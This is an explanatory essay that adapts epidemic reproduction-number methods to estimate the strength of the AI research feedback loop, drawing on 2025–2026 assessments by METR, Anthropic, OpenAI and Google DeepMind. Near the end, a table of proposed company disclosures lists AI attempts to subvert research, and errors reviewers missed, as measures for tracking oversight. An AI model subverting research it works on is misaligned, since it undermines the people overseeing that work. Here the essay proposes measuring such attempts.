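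Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show how to combine the two. Let b(t) be the number of new infections on day t. The people infected a days earlier numbered b(t − a), and each of them infects R × g(a) people today. Adding up all the earlier days gives

b(t) = R × ∫ b(t − a) g(a) da.

If infections are growing exponentially at rate γ, then b(t − a) is e^(−γa) times b(t). Substituting this and cancelling b(t) leaves

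1 = R × ∫ e^(−γa) g(a) da.

The integral is the average of e^(−γa) over all generation intervals. Statisticians call it the moment generating function of the distribution, M, evaluated at −γ. Therefore,

R = 1/M(−γ).

Suppose cases double every 7 days, so that γ is 0.099 per day, and the mean interval is 5 days. If every interval lasts exactly 5 days, R is the growth over 5 days, e^(0.099 × 5), or about 1.64. In the simple SIR model, intervals follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones, and R is 1 + 0.099 × 5, or about 1.50.

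An epidemic with varied generation intervals needs a smaller R to grow at a given speed, because the early infections start new chains sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones. Fixed intervals therefore give the largest R compatible with the observed growth.

The middle column of the table uses a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, calculated from a formula in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*

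| Mean interval, if cases double every 7 days | R with exponential intervals | R with moderately varied intervals | R with fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 5 days | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| 10 days | 1.99 | 2.42 | 2.69 |
| 20 days | 2.98 | 5.00 | 7.25 |

The same growth rate implies a larger R when the interval is longer, and the shape of the interval distribution also matters more. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, Wallinga and Lipsitch combined a growth rate of 0.20 per day with intervals averaging 2.85 days, taken from a modern study of Japanese households. With that average, R could be at most 1.77, and the measured distribution gave 1.73. For hepatitis C, with an average interval of around 20 years, R is 2.9 if the intervals are exponentially distributed and 6.8 if they are all the same length.

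Even the mean interval is easy to get wrong. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish between intervals measured forwards from an infector and intervals measured backwards from a new patient. In a growing epidemic most infectors caught the disease recently, so tracing backwards finds too many short intervals. In the example with exponential intervals, the backward average would be 3.3 days instead of 5, and using it would give an R of 1.33 instead of 1.50.

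None of these errors can move the estimate of R across the threshold of one. For any interval, the formula gives an R above one if cases are rising and below one if they are falling. So growth alone would be enough to tell whether R is above or below one, provided that every case came from an earlier case in the same population.

### Imported cases

Travellers break that condition. Suppose R is 0.8, but infected travellers arrive in numbers that double every 7 days. Each traveller starts a short local chain, so local cases also double every 7 days. With a fixed interval of 5 days, just under half of all cases are local, and the formula gives an R of 1.64, as it would if the travellers infected nobody.

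Leaving the travellers out of the count can still bias the estimate. In New Zealand's 2009 outbreak of H1N1 influenza, the growth of local cases alone implied an R between 1.76 and 2.15. Roberts and Nishiura (2011), in *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, explain that this method attributes infections caused by travellers to local patients. When they included the travellers as a source of infection, their estimate fell to 1.25. It still depended on the interval, ranging from 1.15 for a mean interval of 1.9 days to 1.39 for a mean of 4 days.

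Of the first 28 COVID-19 cases in South Korea, 16 were imported and 12 were local. In *Subcritical Transmission in the Early Stage of COVID-19 in Korea*, Won, Kim and colleagues (2021) estimated R at 0.40 if imported and local patients were equally infectious, and at 1.27 if imported patients infected nobody. Case counts alone were not enough to choose between these estimates, but contact tracing showed that imported patients had infected nine people and local patients only three, so the assumption behind the higher estimate was false.

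Imported cases can also make a country's epidemic look out of control when it isn't. Daily cases in Australia rose sharply in the first half of March 2020, much as they had in countries whose hospitals were overwhelmed, but the vast majority involved returning travellers. In *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic*, Price, Shearer and colleagues (2020) estimated that R was probably below one in every state by mid-March, or somewhat later if quarantine had made the travellers less infectious.

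### Hawkes processes

Seismologists have a similar problem with earthquakes, some of which are aftershocks of others. They often use a Hawkes process, a model in which some events arrive from outside and every event, whatever its origin, temporarily raises the chance of more. The rate of events at time t is

μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …,

where μ is the background rate of outside events, t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past events, and φ describes how the influence of an event fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. It is the multiplication factor under another name.

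If the background rate is constant and the branching ratio n is below one, there are on average 1/(1 − n) events in total for each outside event. With ten outside events a day and an n of 0.8, there are an average of 50 events a day, 40 of them triggered by earlier events. The branching ratio is therefore also the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

An analyst who knows only when events occurred looks for the background rate μ and triggering function φ that make those times most probable. Clustering beyond what chance would produce suggests that events trigger one another, but it can also occur because the background rate rises and falls, and nobody can observe that rate separately.

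Economists and physicists have argued over this in financial markets. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a Hawkes process to price changes in a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract. They found a branching ratio close to one in each two-month period from 1998 to 2011. On that reading, nearly all price changes were reactions to earlier price changes rather than to news.

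Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette had found lower branching ratios that rose as automated trading spread. Hardiman and colleagues attributed these results to the pair's method, which used 30-minute windows and a φ that fades quickly. When they applied the method to simulated data with a true branching ratio of one, its estimates were below one and rose over the years. The windows missed slow reactions but captured more of them as trading sped up.

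Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied with simulations. They generated events that never trigger one another, at a rate that changed from day to day as it does in real trading. Fitting the Hawkes model to these events over two-month periods gave a branching ratio near one for most of the 14 years, although the true value was zero. In another simulation, with a true value of 0.5, they joined two stretches of data with different background rates. A 40% difference between the rates raised the estimate to 0.9, and a 60% difference raised it to 1. The usual test of fit did not reveal the error.

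On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates further than investors expected, and trading surged. A model that assumes the same background pattern every day would count much of that surge as self-triggered.

In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) later let the data determine how flexible the background should be, and strongly rejected a branching ratio of one. Sornette worked on both studies. Too flexible a background can cause the opposite error, absorbing real triggering and pushing the estimate towards zero. The values near one were probably an artefact, but it is less certain how far below one the branching ratio is in these markets.

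The reproduction number is harder to infer for AI research than for markets. Market analysts can pick out short periods when the background rate is roughly steady, but AI research has had no such period. Analysts who fit a Hawkes process with a constant background rate would also mistake a burst of discoveries from one new model for a cascade.

### A lead that nobody can observe

Burtsev's equation for a small lead has the same form as an epidemic in which each generation interval is a fixed delay plus an exponentially distributed wait. If τ is the delay before an improvement helps research and h is the rate at which a lead wears away, the Wallinga–Lipsitch formula gives

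R_AI = (1 + γ/h) × e^(γτ).

If a lead grows at a rate of 0.29 per year and would shrink at a rate of 1 per year without feedback, R_AI is 1.3 for a delay of one month, 1.5 for six months and 1.7 for a year. Researchers have not agreed on a generation interval for AI, and the candidates range from seconds to decades.

The formula also uses the growth rate of a lead, not of AI capability, and no capability chart shows it. Comparing two laboratories gives only a rough estimate of this rate, because they copy each other and have different budgets.

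A loop just above the threshold would be hard to spot. Burtsev notes that it could look like ordinary acceleration at first. At an R_AI of 1.05, with a six-month delay and the same rate of wear, a lead would take about 21 years to double.

### The same curve from two different loops

Staff, chips and money are the equivalent of imported cases in AI research, and all three have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, somewhat more slowly than the supply of chips. Some of the money is AI revenue, which is an outside input to the research loop but not to the wider economic loop.

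Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more outside input speeds up research by 0.6%, and that 1% more software efficiency slows further progress by 0.5% because the remaining ideas are harder. The same curve, with efficiency quadrupling every year, would then fit an R_AI of zero if outside inputs grow 3.2-fold a year, 0.4 if they double each year, or exactly one if they stay fixed.

In this model, perfectly steady growth with rising inputs implies that R_AI is below one, since a stronger loop would make growth speed up. But that inference requires a capability scale precise enough to show a slight bend in the growth curve. Acceleration can also come from the inputs. The next table compares two invented programmes that follow the same accelerating curve.

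| Year | Software efficiency of both programmes | Outside inputs with R_AI = 0.4 | Outside inputs with R_AI = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 170 | 31 | 1 |

If outside inputs stopped growing after the third year, the curves would separate. The subcritical programme would improve 5.5-fold in the fourth year and 3.1-fold in the fifth, while the supercritical one would improve 13-fold and then 30-fold.

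Freezing inputs is like closing a country's borders to see whether an outbreak continues without imported cases. A chip shortage could have a similar effect, but laboratories would probably also change how they do research, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Australia's border closure had the same problem, because the country restricted gatherings in the same weeks.

### Why steady growth does not reveal r

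A capability curve alone doesn't determine the returns ratio r either. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and the curve gives at most the first of these. If the curve shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, even the first rate needs adjusting, because larger training runs also increase that length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore attributes only part of the growth in task length to better software.

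Research effort is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its growth by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by how much a company spends on each. Suppose that in a year software efficiency doubles twice, staff double once and chips for experiments double twice. If the company spends equally on staff and chips, effort has doubled 1.5 times and r is 2/1.5, or 1.33. Now suppose it also spends the same amount on AI agents that do research as on each of the other inputs, and their useful work doubles four times. Effort has then doubled 2.33 times and r is 0.86, so leaving out the agents would move the estimate from below one to above one.

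*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that better statistics can't make up for a poor measure of effort. Its best data come from computer chess, where simply dividing the growth rates probably exaggerates the returns by a large amount. A more careful method estimates the returns at 0.825, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true value could be above one.

### Data that would separate the two readings

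Researchers could distinguish a strong loop from fast-growing inputs with more detailed records from inside AI companies:

- Yearly spending on staff, experiments, training and AI agents that do research, with prices, so that analysts can tell how much of each input the money bought. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the compute that companies use to run such agents.
- The effect of a better model on the speed of research. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and compare their progress.
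- The share of AI-generated improvements that survive testing and reach the next model.
- The date of each important improvement and the date when a model containing it began to help researchers, which would give a distribution of generation intervals.
- The rate at which research gets harder, perhaps from how much a team with the same tools and budget can improve the latest system each year.
- The improvements that each laboratory takes from others, so that nobody mistakes an imported advance for the result of its own loop.

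R_AI has three parts: the effect of better models, the share of improvements that survive, and the rate at which research gets harder. A company that measured them could estimate R_AI without using a capability trend. The comparison between teams would still miss bottlenecks they share. If early access lets one team run more experiments by taking chips from another, the first team's gain would overstate the gain to the whole laboratory.

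## Estimates of the AI research loop in 2025 and 2026

No AI company has published all of these measurements, so estimates of the loop also rely on data from older kinds of software, surveys of staff and a good deal of guesswork. The estimated strength of the loop ranges from about a tenth of what self-sustaining acceleration requires to slightly more than it requires.

### Early estimates of the returns ratio

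The first estimates covered only the returns ratio r. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at 0.825 for computer chess. In 2025, Eth and Davidson relied on an estimate of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. Davidson has since used a central value of 1.2 for AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

That range allows for anything from progress fizzling out to very rapid acceleration once AI does all the research. None of these figures includes how much AI contributes to research today, so they cannot measure the loop's current strength.

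### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that strength by putting numbers into their condition that the product of three quantities must exceed one: r, the effect of software on capability, and the effect of capability on research effort. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7.

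They set r to 1 because algorithms, research staff and the supply of chips had all been improving or growing about threefold a year. For the second number, they compared many models' scores with their training compute and found that each doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points. They assumed that a doubling of software efficiency is worth the same. With these values, the product reaches one if each extra point of capability makes research about 15% more productive.

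The estimate of the third number is a rough calculation because there was almost no direct evidence for it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Multiplying the numbers together gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

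The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose what question it had put to staff and how long they had spent answering. Even an accurate productivity figure would overstate the research speedup, because researchers also need compute for experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had put its overall research speedup "well short of" twofold at the time. The note's author guessed that the overall speedup would reach twofold only when each researcher was about 3.5 times as productive.

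The estimate could also be too low, because it averages over 16 points and AI has probably become more useful with each one. If the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that multiple to 4, each of the later points would have increased productivity by 13%, and the strength of the loop at the end would be 0.8.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

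Cunningham and colleagues took their estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, from a 2024 study of pretraining. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model, but do not repeat the calibration with them. The strengths below come from a separate calculation that uses their formula and keeps the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly progress in algorithms | Research 1.4 times as productive after 16 points | 2 times as productive | 4 times as productive |
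|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The first two productivity figures are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Only combining the two highest inputs crosses the threshold, and that combination fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms had also improved tenfold a year, scores should have risen by about 25 points a year, but Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, or roughly 12 points a year. If the effect of software on capability is reduced until tenfold progress matches that rate, the strength falls back to about 0.6.

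Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort did grow faster, r is lower, because the same progress took more effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the third number, the effect of capability on research effort, without a survey. If companies spend their research money efficiently, this effect equals the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much an extra point of capability improves each one. They derive a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for that improvement from a 2023 study. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, the loop's strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. At the upper value of 0.3, the loop's strength would reach one only if running AI researchers took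 about half the budget.

This method's estimate differs widely from the survey's, and neither is based on good data. The 2023 study predates modern agents, and no company has published the share of its budget that goes to running AI researchers. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

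### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the same scale. Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so he disagrees with them about the inputs. If their other two values are kept, that strength would mean that 16 points of capability had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

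That range is plausible, close to what workers outside the leading laboratories report and far below what Anthropic's staff reported. Naam also expects diminishing returns, arguing that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Some of the improvement in AI may therefore be needed just to stop progress from slowing. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

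Naam also argued in September 2026, using public data, that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later METR published evidence from inside a laboratory.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

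METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

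The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of its rivals.

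Evidence from unreleased models points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Including internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. This helps explain how Naam and METR could see different trends in the same few months.

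METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research.

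Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public report includes a table listing the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss.

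### What a doubled speed implies for the loop

METR measured speed and judged what caused it, but did not estimate the strength of the loop. The calibration model gives a rough way to relate speed to the loop's strength.

If the loop has a constant strength F below one, and staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, progress in the model eventually settles at 1/(1 − F) times its speed without the loop. This is the same sum as for a subcritical family line. A strength of 0.5 doubles the speed of progress. If AI caused only 80% of Anthropic's doubling in speed, other causes alone would have multiplied the speed by 1.2. AI then multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4.

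METR's result is compatible with the calibration's estimate of 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. It is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress at most 1.25 times as fast.

But the doubling does not show that the loop is below one either, because a supercritical loop would also pass through a twofold speedup on its way to larger ones. The formula gives the speed after the loop has settled, and it may not have settled yet, since AI has been speeding up Anthropic's research for only months. A subcritical loop would soon level off, while a supercritical one would keep accelerating progress until something weakened it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that the loop is supercritical.

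In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) used the doubling to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her calculation, capability depends on both software and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. She allows for a range of two to three times.

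Researchers need compute as well as labour to improve software. If both matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in software, so software progress that is two to three times faster requires a labour speedup of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore puts the present labour speedup at about ten times, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

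In the calibration, the loop would reach the threshold of one if research became twelve times as productive over 16 points. However, the new reports concern more capable internal models, so the gain has to be spread over more points. A rise from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift would imply a loop above one only if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in between, or fewer than four if labour supplies only half of research effort. Both calculations also rely on staff estimates of their own productivity.

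Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the loop stays strong as research gets harder, and neither METR's doubling nor Cotra's own estimate of the labour speedup shows that it will.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

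In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

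Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

This threshold depends on the speed of progress and its cause. A loop that settled at half of critical strength could cross it without progress ever becoming self-sustaining, while a loop that had only just become supercritical might not cross it for some time. Tracking speed still makes sense for a company deciding when to add safeguards, because speed determines how much time people have to react.

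### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

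The doubling is clear progress, but it would not translate directly into faster research even if nothing else limited research speed. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. The unfinished tasks may also be the ones that hold up a project, so a researcher can still be waiting on half the work after an agent has done the rest in ten minutes.

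OpenAI's spending figure is more useful for estimating the loop. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and experiments also take a large part of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the cost of running AI researchers was negligible in the years behind their calibration, but it no longer is. A larger budget share for AI researchers raises the third number in the Cunningham formula, but faster growth in research effort lowers r, so the loop could become stronger or weaker.

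In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but the company saw no significant speedup in its progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

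In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The remark included no estimate of speed, automation or loop strength. Things may have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI contributes a lot to progress without making it faster than the earlier trend. Naam's point that AI is needed to maintain the pace would fit the second case.

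Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's July note suggests several reasons, including that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and that some of the extra code may do jobs so minor that nobody would have bothered with them before.

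### What companies could publish

The three main unknowns, according to Cunningham and colleagues, are how fast algorithms are improving inside companies, how research spending is divided between its inputs, and how much models contribute directly to research. Their requests focus on the strength of the loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that also cover safety research and whether people can still oversee the work.

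| Measurement | Who asks for it | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | Speed of algorithmic progress, and so r |
| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in research effort, and so r |
| Compute used for experiments, training and AI researchers | Both | Loop strength and bottlenecks |
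| Numbers of researchers and engineers | Both | Growth in research effort, and automation |
| Share of technical advances that AI produces | Cunningham and colleagues | Automation, and part of loop strength |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | Cunningham and colleagues | The effect of capability on research |
| Trials comparing people with AI | Chan and colleagues | Automation |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people | Chan and colleagues | Automation |
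| How researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | Automation and oversight |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions, and its permissions | Chan and colleagues | Automation and oversight |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research, and errors that reviewers missed | Chan and colleagues | Oversight |

Cunningham and colleagues would ideally test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. As an inexpensive substitute, they suggest that a company ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but several hundred from people who run experiments every day would improve on assuming a ratio from one news report, as Whitfill and Wu had to.

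Surveys also become more useful when a company repeats them. If Anthropic asked the same staff the same question after each new model and published the answers with the model's ECI score, outsiders could estimate how much difference each extra point made. A constant tendency to exaggerate would matter less, because it would cancel out when they compared surveys.

Companies have reason to keep the most valuable figures secret, since rivals could learn from them where research money is best spent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They consider the distribution of compute and the number of researchers the easiest measures to estimate from outside, and they want independent groups to start with public sources for these.
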